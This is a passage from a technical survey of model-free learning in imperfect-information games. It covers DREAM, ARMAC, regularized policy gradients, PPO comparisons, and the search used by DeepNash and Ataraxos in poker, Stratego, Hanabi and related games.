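### DREAM learns what to expect

Steinberger and colleagues first tried Deep CFR with outcome sampling, so that it could learn from complete plays, and it performed poorly. Their program DREAM adds a *baseline*, which is a network's prediction of what each action will earn. The estimate for an action that the program takes is

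baseline + (result − baseline) / probability of taking the action

and for any other action it is just the baseline. Suppose calling with the King wins 2 chips, the baseline predicts 1.8, and the program calls half the time. When it calls, the estimate is 1.8 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.2. When it folds, the estimate for calling is 1.8. The average is 2, as it should be, and each estimate is off by only 0.2. Without a baseline, the estimates would be 4 and 0.

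A poor baseline leaves the average correct but removes less of the variation. AIVAT, which removes luck from match results, uses the same idea. But DREAM has no model of the cards, so it corrects only for the players' choices.

To play the average strategy, DREAM saves the network from every iteration, picks one at random before each game, and uses it throughout.

In Leduc poker, DREAM matched a variant of Deep CFR that uses a resettable simulator when both visited about the same number of positions. It needed roughly a hundredth as many samples as NFSP. In flop hold'em, DREAM reached a far lower exploitability than NFSP after several days of training. That comparison is less certain because the researchers could only estimate exploitability. They trained a DQN-style opponent to beat each strategy and measured how much the opponent won, which may miss weaknesses that a perfect opponent would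 find.

DREAM's theoretical guarantee shows what outcome sampling can still cost. The bound on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, but part of it contains the factor

(|A| / ε)^d

where |A| is the number of actions, ε is the share of decisions at which the program explores at random, and *d* is the largest number of decisions a player can face in one game. With two actions, ten decisions and ε = 0.5, the factor is about a million. The baseline makes the estimates much better in practice, but the bound does not take credit for that.

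### ARMAC replays its old strategies

Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, remove the division altogether. Their program, ARMAC, saves its past strategies along with the critics that evaluated them. To update one player's strategy, it repeats these steps many times:

1. It picks one of its past iterations at random and has the opponent use the strategy from that iteration.
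2. It plays a complete hand, with the learning player free to explore.
3. At each of the learning player's decisions, it asks the critic from the same past iteration for the advantage of every action, including those the player did not take.
4. It trains a network to predict the average of these advantages at each information set.

The program then applies regret matching to the averages. It doesn't need to divide by the probability of its own actions, because the critic supplies a value for every action. Since the old opponents reach each information set as often as they did originally, the iterations get the same weights as in CFR.

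Suppose player 2 bet every Jack in one past iteration and a third of them in another, never betting the Queen. The chance that player 1 would be dealt the King and face a bet after checking was 1/6 in the first iteration and 1/18 in the second, so three-quarters of the relevant hands come from the first. If calling had an advantage of 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second, ARMAC's average is 1.25. CFR's total regret is 1.5/6 + 0.5/18 = 5/18, which is 1.25 times the sum of the two probabilities, 4/18. That sum multiplies the average for every action at the information set, so regret matching produces the same strategy. Gruslys and colleagues prove this in general, assuming the networks are accurate. The error in the second theorem of 2018 was to add up advantages without these weights.

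In exchange, ARMAC depends on its critic being accurate. Outcome sampling's estimates are noisy but correct on average, whereas the critic's errors do not average out. In a large game, most positions will be new to the critic, so it has to generalise from similar ones.

Gruslys and colleagues tested ARMAC in three small games and measured NashConv, the total that players could gain by deviating. The best runs reached:

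| Game | ARMAC's NashConv | Compared with NFSP |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.18 | no clear ranking reported |
| Goofspiel with five cards | 0.5 | worse |
| Liar's Dice | 0.095 | better |

ARMAC did much better in all three games than a method that combined outcome sampling, baselines and a regret network. Steinberger and colleagues had tested a similar method without a baseline, but the two teams' results differ considerably. Gruslys and colleagues point out that the DREAM experiments used a much larger network, inputs designed for poker, and over eleven times as many training examples in a comparable period. Because the set-ups differ so much, the published figures don't show whether DREAM or ARMAC is better.

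### What counts as the program's own experience

DREAM and ARMAC never return to an earlier position or compute the probability of a card, so an episode-only simulator is enough for both. But they train with information that a player at a real table would not have. ARMAC's critic and DREAM's baseline network receive both players' observations, which in poker include both private hands. The networks that choose actions receive only their own player's cards.

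| Method | Simulator needed for training | Sees both hands in training | What it keeps from earlier play |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | episode-only | no | recent steps, and a sample of its own best responses |
| Regret policy gradients | episode-only | no | nothing beyond the current networks |
| Deep CFR | resettable | no | samples of past advantages and strategies |
| DREAM | episode-only | yes, for its baseline | samples of past advantages, recent steps, and past networks |
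| ARMAC | episode-only | yes, for its critic | up to 1,024 past strategies |

Seeing both hands makes the critic's task easier. When player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, calling yields either +2 or −2, depending on player 2's card. A critic that sees both cards can predict the result exactly, while one that sees only the Queen can at best learn the average.

Srinivasan and colleagues set the standard that agents should learn "purely from their own experience". Only NFSP and the regret policy gradients meet it on a strict reading. DREAM and ARMAC meet the weaker standard of not needing a perfect model. The difference has no practical effect in self-play but would matter in games against strangers.

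### How many plays are enough?

None of these experiments shows how much experience learning requires in general. Theorists have studied this question for programs that store a separate strategy for each information set, without a network to generalise between them. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm, IXOMD, that learns from complete plays of an unknown game. It needs the legal actions at each information set it encounters, and rough limits on the number of actions and the length of the game. It does not need a list of information sets or any probabilities.

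After each game, IXOMD adjusts its strategy only at the information sets it visited. Like outcome sampling, it divides each result by the probability of its own actions, but it first adds a small constant to that probability. If it made ten choices, each with probability 1/2, a constant of 0.01 means the result is multiplied by about 91 instead of 1,024. This makes the estimates slightly wrong on average but far less erratic.

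Let X and Y be the numbers of information sets of the two players, and A and B their numbers of actions. After T plays, the average strategies are within about

(X√A + Y√B) / √T

of equilibrium, measured by NashConv and leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the length of the game. CFR's known bound has the same form, except that T counts passes through the entire game instead of single plays. Worst-case theory therefore hardly penalizes a program for lacking a model, although in practice CFR does much better than its bound.

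IXOMD's guarantee also covers a single player facing an opponent who may change strategy after every play, so it could in principle learn at a real table. The method that Farina and Sandholm published in 2021 also works there, but its error bound falls only with the fourth root of T. Halving the error takes sixteen times as many plays under that bound, compared with four times as many under IXOMD's.

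Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, reduced the number of plays needed to reach an error of ε from about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² to about

(XA + YB) / ε²

They also proved that no algorithm can do better in every game of a given size, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the game's length. Their algorithms use *balanced* exploration, taking each action in proportion to the number of the player's information sets that can follow it. If one action can lead to nine later situations and another to only one, the program explores the first action nine times out of ten. A program that chose between them equally would spend half its plays on a single situation. Balanced exploration requires knowing in advance how the player's own decisions branch, while IXOMD does not. The better bound therefore requires knowing some of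 the rules, but not the probabilities of the cards.

In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets and two actions. If payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the older formula gives 1.44 million plays and the newer one 240,000, ignoring the omitted factors. Limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴ information sets and up to three actions at each, so the newer formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ plays. At ten million hands per second, a simulator would need about 9,500 years, and the resulting strategy would still be crude. A player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand of limit hold'em, so an error of 1% of the payoff range is 480 mbb/hand, almost ten times what a professional aims to win. No-limit hold'em would require far more plays.

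Learning hold'em from experience may still be possible despite these figures. The lower bound means that some games of this size require that many plays, but those can be games where nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Poker is much more regular, since a pair of eights plays much like a pair of nines. In flop hold'em, Deep CFR represented its strategy for over a billion information sets with a network of just 98,948 parameters.

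But the guarantees are of little use in large games once a program relies on a network to generalise. Brown and colleagues prove that Deep CFR's average regret eventually falls below a limit that depends on how accurately its networks fit their training data. That limit is proportional to the number of information sets. Flop hold'em has about a billion of them, so even a tiny error makes the limit larger than any amount a player could lose.

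## Do plain policy-gradient methods find strategies that are hard to exploit?

Fictitious play and regret-based learning use results from past iterations, so the programs built on them keep large memories or hundreds of old networks. A plain policy-gradient method keeps only its current strategy. After each batch of self-play, it shifts probability towards the actions that have just done well. In games with hidden information, a program that learns this way can cycle through strategies without settling on one.

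### Why self-play circles

In ordinary Matching Pennies, player 1 wins 1 chip if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose Heads half the time. Let *a* be how far player 1's probability of Heads is above one-half, and *b* the same for player 2. Player 1 then wins 4ab on average. Player 1 gains by leaning the same way as player 2, while player 2 gains by leaning the opposite way to player 1. If both take a gradient step of size 0.05 at the same moment, the new values are

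a′ = a + 0.2b

b′ = b − 0.2a

Squaring and adding these gives a′² + b′² = 1.04(a² + b²), so every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.04. If player 1 starts at 60% Heads and player 2 at 50%, they circle the equilibrium in about 32 steps and end almost twice as far from it as they began. With smaller steps, they still move away from the equilibrium, but more slowly.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that the circling also happens in sequential games. They studied a family of learning rules in which players favour the actions with the best total results so far, with a penalty for extreme strategies. In any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, strategies updated in infinitely small steps keep returning close to where they started, without spiralling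 outwards or settling down.

The average of the strategies in a loop can still be close to equilibrium, which is why CFR and fictitious play use average strategies. But averaging is awkward with neural networks, because a network with the averaged weights of two others does not generally play the average of their strategies. A method whose latest strategy converges would not need averaging.

### Pulling the strategies inwards

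One remedy is to pull both players towards a fixed strategy. In Matching Pennies, subtract a² from player 1's payoff and b² from player 2's, which is a quadratic pull of strength 2 towards uniform play. Each step of size 0.05 now also moves both players a tenth of the way back to one-half:

a′ = 0.9a + 0.2b

b′ = 0.9b − 0.2a

The squared distance is now multiplied by 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85 at each step, so the players are ten times closer to equilibrium after about 28 steps. With steps larger than 0.2, the strategies would spiral outwards despite the pull.

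The pull towards uniform play doesn't shift the solution of Matching Pennies, because uniform play is already the equilibrium. In most games, it does. If the prize for Tails is doubled, for example, both players should choose Heads two-thirds of the time. With the same pull, they instead choose Heads with probabilities 7/13 and 9/13, and their exploitabilities add up to 0.15.

A weaker pull shifts the solution less. With a strength of 0.2, the players would settle at about 0.65 and 0.68, for a total exploitability of 0.02. But steps of size 0.05 are too large at this strength, and the strategies spiral outwards again. The program therefore has to reduce the step size along with the pull.

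The other option is to keep the pull strong and re-centre it. Once the players have settled, the program makes their new strategies the centre of the pull and starts again:

| Round | Player 1's chance of Heads | Player 2's chance of Heads | Total exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.692 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.639 | 0.734 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.078 |
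| 4 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.045 |

Each round brings the pair of strategies 45% closer to the equilibrium, and after ten rounds both probabilities are within 0.001 of two-thirds.

### Regularized Nash Dynamics

Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) applies the second remedy to games with many decisions. It grew out of the 2020 paper by Perolat and colleagues. The program changes the payoffs so that whenever a player takes action *a* at information set *I*, that player pays the opponent

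α · log(σ(I, a) / μ(I, a))

Here σ is the player's current strategy, μ is the reference strategy it is pulled toward, and α is the strength of the pull. Suppose the reference bets the Jack half the time, the current strategy bets it 80% of the time, and α is 0.2. The player then pays the opponent 0.09 chips for each bet and receives 0.18 from the opponent for each check. This costs the player an average of 0.04 chips per decision. The game remains zero-sum because the chips only move between the players.

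Training repeats three steps:

1. Change the payoffs using the current reference, which is uniform play at the start.
2. Train by self-play until the strategies settle.
3. Make the result the new reference.

Perolat and colleagues proved that, with a fixed reference and infinitely small steps, the strategies approach the changed game's equilibrium exponentially fast. They also proved that re-centring leads to an equilibrium of the original game, for a version in which the payments also depend on how likely the opponent and chance are to allow each situation. The second proof requires every equilibrium to give every action a nonzero probability. Kuhn poker doesn't meet this condition, because player 2 must always call with the King, but they conjecture that the result holds anyway.

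In Leduc poker, a neural-network version with a gradually weakening pull reached a NashConv of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for NFSP. Training sometimes diverged when the pull became too weak. Perolat and colleagues suspect that the 2018 regret policy gradients converged in Leduc because their bonus for unpredictable play also acts as a pull, towards uniform play.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the pull into the update and left the game's payoffs alone. Their method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), chooses the next strategy at each information set by maximizing

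Σ σ(a) · q(a) − α · KL(σ, μ) − (1/η) · KL(σ, σₜ)

The first term is the expected payoff, where q(a) is the value of action *a* against the current opponent. KL(σ, μ) is the sum of σ(a) · log(σ(a)/μ(a)) over the actions, which measures how far σ is from μ. The second term therefore pulls the strategy towards the reference μ, called the *magnet*. The third keeps it close to the current strategy σₜ, with a larger step size η allowing larger changes. The solution has a simple form:

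σₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [σₜ(a) · μ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has checked the King and faces a bet. Calling wins 2 chips and folding loses 1, whatever player 2's strategy. Player 1 currently calls half the time, the magnet is uniform, α is 1 and η is 0.1. One update raises the probability of calling to 57%, and with repeated updates it settles at 95%. The pull toward the magnet keeps player 1 folding one time in twenty, even though folding is always worse. With α at 0.5, the probability of calling would settle at 99.8%.

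This kind of slightly noisy solution is called a *quantal response equilibrium*. Sokota and colleagues proved that MMD with a fixed magnet converges to it exponentially fast if the step size is no larger than α/L², where L depends on the size of the payoffs. For games with several decisions in a row, the proof applies only if the program updates the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's actions. It does not cover updating the probabilities for one decision at a time, which is what a neural network normally outputs.

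The one-decision version nevertheless converged in all four small games that Sokota and colleagues tried, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. With a weakening pull or a moving magnet, it did about as well as CFR or better, though CFR+ did better still. In Leduc, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the 2020 method needed 200,000. These tests used exact action values, so they showed that the update rule works, but not that a program can learn good strategies from sampled hands.

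According to *NashDreamer* (2026), R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while MMD is only guaranteed to reach a quantal response equilibrium. That comparison assumes that MMD's magnet stays fixed. Kubíček and colleagues say that moving the magnet or weakening its pull eventually leads to a Nash equilibrium too, at least when the updates apply to whole sequences of actions.

### A proof for ordinary policy gradients

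Updating one decision at a time is harder to analyse because a player's expected winnings depend on products of probabilities from successive decisions. A gradient method could get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves, even though a large change would. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy-gradient method comes close to a regularized equilibrium at some point during self-play, but not that it stays there.

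Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* that the final strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty disappears when strategies are described by the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, because a player's winnings are a linear function of those probabilities. A strategy that no small change improves is then a best response, as long as every information set comes up often enough. For example, if player 1 in Kuhn poker never checked the King, self-play would give no information about whether to call with it after checking.

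The theorem has these conditions:

- The game has two players, is zero-sum, and has perfect recall.
- A pull towards random play applies throughout training.
- The players update in turn, with one learning faster than the other.
- Every action keeps at least a small fixed probability.
- At the start of some games, each player picks one of their own information sets at random and takes the actions that lead towards it.
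- The program stores separate numbers for each information set, without a neural network to generalise between them.

Under these conditions, the number of updates and sampled plays grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. The result is important in principle because it shows that policy gradients can find equilibria from sampled play without averaging, but it gives no useful assurance for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. The exploration rule also requires a list of each player's information sets, so the program needs a description of how its decisions branch.

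### DeepNash

The first success of regularized policy gradients in a very large game came before this theory. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which combined R-NaD with a deep neural network. It learned from scratch, through self-play, how to arrange its pieces and how to play. During games, it did not search or explicitly model its opponent.

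DeepNash played Stratego at the level of human experts in tests against people on the online platform Gravon and against eight Stratego programs. It was not superhuman, but Ataraxos later surpassed the best humans by adding search to a policy trained in a similar way.

The paper also says training converged to an approximate equilibrium. Nobody can calculate a best response in a game as large as Stratego, so the evidence for convergence consists of results against particular opponents.

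### The 7,000-run comparison

Meanwhile, policy-gradient methods without special game theory had a poor reputation. The most widely used is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. With a typical limit of 20%, there is no benefit in raising an action's probability from 50% to more than 60% in one update. In 2022, Sokota and colleagues trained networks for two board games with hidden pieces. MMD clearly beat PPO, whose exploitability did not fall reliably, but they had tuned MMD's settings for those games and left PPO's at their defaults.

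In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that PPO needed only better settings. PPO already has counterparts to MMD's three terms. It maximizes payoff, limits the size of each update, and usually includes a bonus for *entropy*, or unpredictability. This bonus differs only by a constant from a pull towards a uniform magnet. MMD works best with a larger bonus than is usual for single-agent tasks, so earlier researchers may never have tried suitable values.

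They hypothesized that well-tuned generic policy gradients do at least as well as deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, CFR or *double oracle*. Double oracle builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly finding the best mixture of those it already has and adding a best response to that mixture.

To test this, Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games, typically in 30 to 90 seconds:

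| Game | What is hidden | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice each | the opponent's dice | 15.7 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | the opponent's marks | 6.0 million |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | the opponent's marks | 23.3 million |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | the opponent's pieces | 6.1 million |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | the opponent's pieces | 27.3 million |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another, or loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions. Leduc poker, the usual test game, has only 936 information sets, so a program can visit each one many times. In the larger games, it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

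The researchers tested seven methods. For each method in each game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three training runs for each combination. They then trained the best five combinations again, ten times each, so that a lucky run in the first stage could not decide the result. The 7,000 runs, each 10 million steps long, took more than 345,000 processor hours in total.

| Method | Type | Exploitability compared with the others |
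|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and MMD | generic policy gradients | lowest overall, and about level with one another |
| R-NaD | policy gradient with a moving reference | matched them in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | fictitious play | matched them in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | double oracle | occasionally found an equilibrium in Dark Hex, mostly poor |
| ESCHER | CFR | uncompetitive in all five games |

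PPG (phasic policy gradient) is a variant of PPO. In direct matches, the three generic methods also beat or drew with all the others.

This is the best evidence that plain policy gradients can find strategies that are hard to exploit. The search over settings was the same size for every method, but the starting points were not equally good. The generic methods started with the entropy bonus that Sokota and colleagues used in 2022 when tuning MMD on two of these five games. Most other settings started from the defaults in public software. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might exist outside the range they searched, and that all the methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. They also tested only one program from each of the older families, which left out DREAM and ARMAC, for example.

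Settings can make a large difference. *GARIP* (2026) compares regularized methods in Leduc poker and reports a NashConv of 0.23 for R-NaD and 0.55 for MMD at default settings. Its own method, which pulls the strategy toward a running average of past strategies, reached 0.07. The methods tied when each used its best settings.

The comparison also does not show that PPO does not need a pull. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games with Continuous Actions* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) tested PPO in three simple games where players choose a number instead of picking from a list. Adding a pull, in the form of a magnet, reduced exploitability at least tenfold. The paper's full method represents a strategy as a mixture of bell curves, so a poker program can learn its own bet sizes and mix between them. This means policy gradients can handle continuous choices,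 although the method's guarantees cover only games much simpler than poker.

### Does the result carry over to poker?

None of the five games is poker. Liar's Dice comes closest, because players receive private information by chance and bluff about it in their bids. The other four have no chance events, and their hidden information comes from the players' own moves. In 3×3 Dark Hex, the first player can win every time and so doesn't need to randomize the way a poker player must.

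The games in the comparison also differ from no-limit hold'em in their payoffs. They end in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw, while a player can lose anything from half a big blind to 200 big blinds in a hand of no-limit hold'em. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, name this wide range as an obstacle to learning no-limit hold'em by self-play alone, and note that earlier policy-gradient programs restricted the available bets to cope with it.

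In poker, exact exploitability results for regularized policy gradients come mainly from Kuhn and Leduc. These results are good, but they are weak evidence about games where a neural network has to generalise. The board-game results of Rudolph and colleagues could plausibly carry over to poker, since nothing in the methods depends on board games, but they did not test this. Two of the 2026 policy-gradient methods have played full hold'em against the program Slumbot, but those matches do not measure exploitability.

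### Generals.io

In the strategy game Generals.io, each player tries to find and capture the opponent's base on a map mostly hidden by fog. Straka and colleagues wanted to see whether PPO would work in a game this large if the program played only against its current self. Earlier programs for large strategy games had also trained against older versions of themselves, which protects a program from forgetting how to beat them.

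The resulting agent, which later beat the two strongest human players, learned by PPO with an entropy bonus. Straka and colleagues left out MMD's penalty for moving away from the previous strategy because they found that training was stable without it.

An untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures a distant base, so the researchers first placed the two bases only two to six steps apart and gradually increased the distance. They also gave the network a memory of earlier observations, such as where it had seen the enemy base.

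The agent that played on the public ladder used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. From the 4,000th update onwards, the averaged network always beat the latest one, by 65 rating points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains ways of dealing with opponents that the latest network no longer faces, but they leave open when and why weight averaging helps. The technique resembles the averaging in CFR, except that CFR averages strategies instead of weights.

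The results are only indirect evidence about exploitability. The fixed network stayed on the ladder for two months and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. The strongest human had 256 games in which to look for a weakness and still lost almost three-quarters of them. But an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent might do much better, and the study does not include such a test.

### Noise from mixed strategies

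PPO has to estimate how much better each action was than the program's average play in that position. It usually does this with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Straka and colleagues also used. A critic predicts the value V of each position. After every move, the program compares its new prediction with the old one:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any payoff received at that step. The estimated advantage of a move is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on, where λ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much weight the later δ terms get.

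Fan and Farina show that this works less well when good play is random. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies chooses Heads, and player 2, who cannot see the choice, picks Heads 55% of the time. Player 1's choice is worth 0.1 chips on average. With λ at 1 and player 1 choosing evenly, GAE's estimate is +1 or −1, depending on player 2's choice. Even with a perfect critic, it takes about 400 plays to reduce the standard error to 0.05. If player 2 could see player 1's choice, the best reply would always be the same and this noise would disappear. In most single-agent tasks, the noise fades as the program stops exploring, but in poker it remains because a good strategy keeps randomizing.

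Fan and Farina's alternative, called *Q-boosting*, uses a critic that predicts the value Q of each action as well as each position. The later terms become

δₜ⁺ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

where V is the average of Q over the actions the current strategy might take. Once player 2 has picked Heads or Tails, a perfect critic already expects the resulting payoff, so the surprise is zero. The estimate for player 1's choice is then 0.1 every time. DREAM's baseline removes the same kind of noise from estimates of regret.

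With λ at 1, Q-boosting gives the correct gradient on average even if the critic is inaccurate, and a sufficiently accurate critic makes the estimates less noisy than GAE's. Fan and Farina set λ to 0.95, which allows a small bias. Their critic sees both players' hidden information during training, as ARMAC's does, so the method also does not meet the strict 2018 standard. It must also sum values over every available action, which is practical only when there are few actions.

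In Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games from the 7,000-run comparison, PPO with Q-boosting reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO, PPG and MMD, while using about 5% more computation. Those tuned versions were already less exploitable than the ones Rudolph and colleagues had reported. PPO with Q-boosting also beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program for dou dizhu, after about 40% as much training.

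## Can an agent trained without a model still search when it plays?

A network trained by policy gradients (a *policy network*) can play on its own, but its strategy, or *policy*, sometimes contains obvious mistakes. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) gives an example from Battleships, in which two players hide ships on a grid and take turns shooting at each other's squares. Late in a game on a small board, the opponent's last ship could be in only two places, which together covered five squares. A network trained with R-NaD for three days aimed at those squares less than 45% of the time.

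Searching through the remaining possibilities would prevent this mistake, but a search has to start in the middle of a game. Kubíček and colleagues acknowledge that adding search makes a model-free program depend on a model while it plays. Some kinds of search need more of a model than others.

### One more training step

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, proposed a search that does not solve a subgame. Instead, it makes one more training update, but only at the decision the player now faces. Its estimates of each action's value are much better than those in training because it can spend a second or more on a single position:

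1. Draw a possible hidden state, given what the player has seen and assuming that everyone has followed the trained policy.
2. Try each legal action from that state, and let the trained policy play on for all players.
3. Repeat until time runs out, and average the results for each action.
4. Put the averages into the training algorithm's update formula, and use the resulting probabilities to choose an action.

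A search is *update-equivalent* to a training algorithm if it plays every action with the same probability as the algorithm's next policy would. The search starts from the original trained policy at each decision, even if it has searched earlier in the same game. With enough play-outs, its decisions over a whole game are therefore equivalent to a single training step, and any guarantee for that step also applies to the search. The training algorithm's latest policy has to be good, which rules out CFR.

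Suppose player 1's trained policy in the modified Matching Pennies chooses Heads half the time, while player 2's chooses Heads 70% of the time. In the play-outs, Heads earns player 1 an average of 0.7 and Tails 0.6. A search that took the better action would always choose Heads, which is easy to exploit. The search can instead multiply each action's trained probability by e^(q/β) and rescale, where q is the action's value and a larger β keeps the result closer to the trained policy. With β at 0.2, the probability of Heads rises from 50% to 62%, and player 1's exploitability falls from 0.17 to 0.04.

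This search spends all its time on the information set the player is actually in. If the only public information were the number of moves made, DeepStack and ReBeL would have to consider every situation that could arise after that many moves.

The theory is strongest for cooperative games, where Sokota and colleagues proved that a small enough step never lowers the expected score. They tested the search in Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own. It raised a trained policy's average score from 24.24 to 24.62 out of 25, taking two seconds per move. The best earlier methods scored 24.61 and 24.62 but took 450 and 180 seconds per move. In a version with more hidden cards, the new search scored 24.28, compared with 24.18 for the best earlier methods.

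For games with opponents, the search uses the update from magnetic mirror descent, which also pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy called the magnet. The support for using this update comes from experiments in which repeated updates converged, not from a proof that one update makes a policy harder to exploit. In 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex, adding the search to a policy that moved at random cut its estimated exploitability from 74 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. A policy trained for ten million steps reached 20 without any search.

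### One move by Ataraxos

Ataraxos applies the same idea to Stratego. Sokota and colleagues used self-play to train a setup network to arrange the forty pieces and a move network to choose moves and predict who will win. They then trained a third network, the *belief network*, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using games the finished policy played against itself, where every piece's identity was known. The belief network predicts one piece at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account.

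Suppose Ataraxos has 25 legal moves. It chooses among them as follows:

1. The belief network draws 40 possible sets of identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. The simulator sets up each of the 40 boards and tries all 25 moves on it, which makes 1,000 play-outs. The move network then plays the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. The move network predicts the result from each final position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Ataraxos averages these predictions for each of the 25 moves.
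4. Ataraxos updates the move network's probabilities and picks a move at random from the result.

The update formula is

π(m) ∝ [e^(q(m)) · ρ(m)^α · π₀(m)^β]^(1/(α+β))

where q(m) is the average for move *m* and π₀(m) is the probability that the move network originally gave it. ρ is the magnet, which picks one of the movable pieces at random and then one of that piece's moves. The strengths of the two pulls are α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. This is the formula for magnetic mirror descent with a step size of 1/β.

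With these settings, small differences in value can greatly change how often a move is played. Suppose there are only two moves, the magnet gives them equal probability, and the move network gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the second move's value in the play-outs is 0.05 higher, Ataraxos plays it 82% of the time. Steps this large would be risky in training, where changing the network for one position affects its play in others, but the search changes only the current decision.

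Step 2 needs a resettable simulator because the play-outs start from 40 different mid-game boards. The simulator also needs the real game's move history, because competitive Stratego limits how long one piece may chase another through repeated positions. But Ataraxos never lists all the possible arrangements of pieces.

The belief network assumes that the opponent has been playing the way Ataraxos would, which is often wrong against a human. This would count as unsafe subgame solving, and Ataraxos has no gadget game to make it safe. But the assumption is deliberate, because the search imitates a step of self-play and so has to estimate how well each move does in self-play.

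### Results in four games

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws over three weeks. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If the games were independent and the players equally strong, Ataraxos's chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be about 1 in 3,900. Ataraxos took an average of 1.26 seconds per move on one H100 graphics processor.

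Training the setup and move networks took a week on 16 of these processors, and training the belief network took four days on four. The total cost was less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, the earlier Stratego program, cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train and played over thirty times as many games. They saved time partly by training the move network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast, and the network also learned more from each game.

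The two programs never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works.

The same methods produced programs for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces on each side, and for Hanabi and dou dizhu. All of them can play with or without search:

| Game | Measure | Policy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | rating | 2095 | 2218 |
| Barrage Stratego | share of points against Niemeijer | 55% | 67% |
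| Hanabi, two players | perfect games | 70% | 78% |
| Hanabi, five players | perfect games | 27% | 58% |
| Dou dizhu | average score against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

The gain in Stratego is 123 rating points, which would normally mean scoring about 67% against the policy alone. Sokota and colleagues caution that ratings can understate a stronger player's advantage in this game, because good players randomize so much.

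The Barrage result is less certain. Niemeijer played 50 games against the policy alone and then 50 against the version with search, so a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. On the other hand, he had 50 games to study the program's style before search was added.

The evidence is clearest in Hanabi, where each version using search played 10,000 games. Teams did better when more of their players searched. In the five-player game, the share of perfect games rose from 27% to 39% when one player searched and to 58% when all five did.

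Further tests in Stratego show which parts of the search matter:

| Search | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
| 200 play-outs instead of 1,000 | 2189 |
| 10 moves deep instead of 40 | 2189 |
| No pull towards the magnet | 2174 |
| Beliefs based on random play instead of the belief network | 2148 |
| No search | 2095 |
| No pull towards the trained policy | 1733 |

The pull towards the trained policy is essential, because without it search made Ataraxos 362 points worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search picking moves that exploit quirks of the move network, which other opponents do not share. The belief network seems to help, but the margins of error for search with it and search with cruder beliefs overlap. Even search with the cruder beliefs beat the policy alone.

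Extra computing time has limited value because the search imitates only a single update, even if it had a perfect estimate of every move's value.

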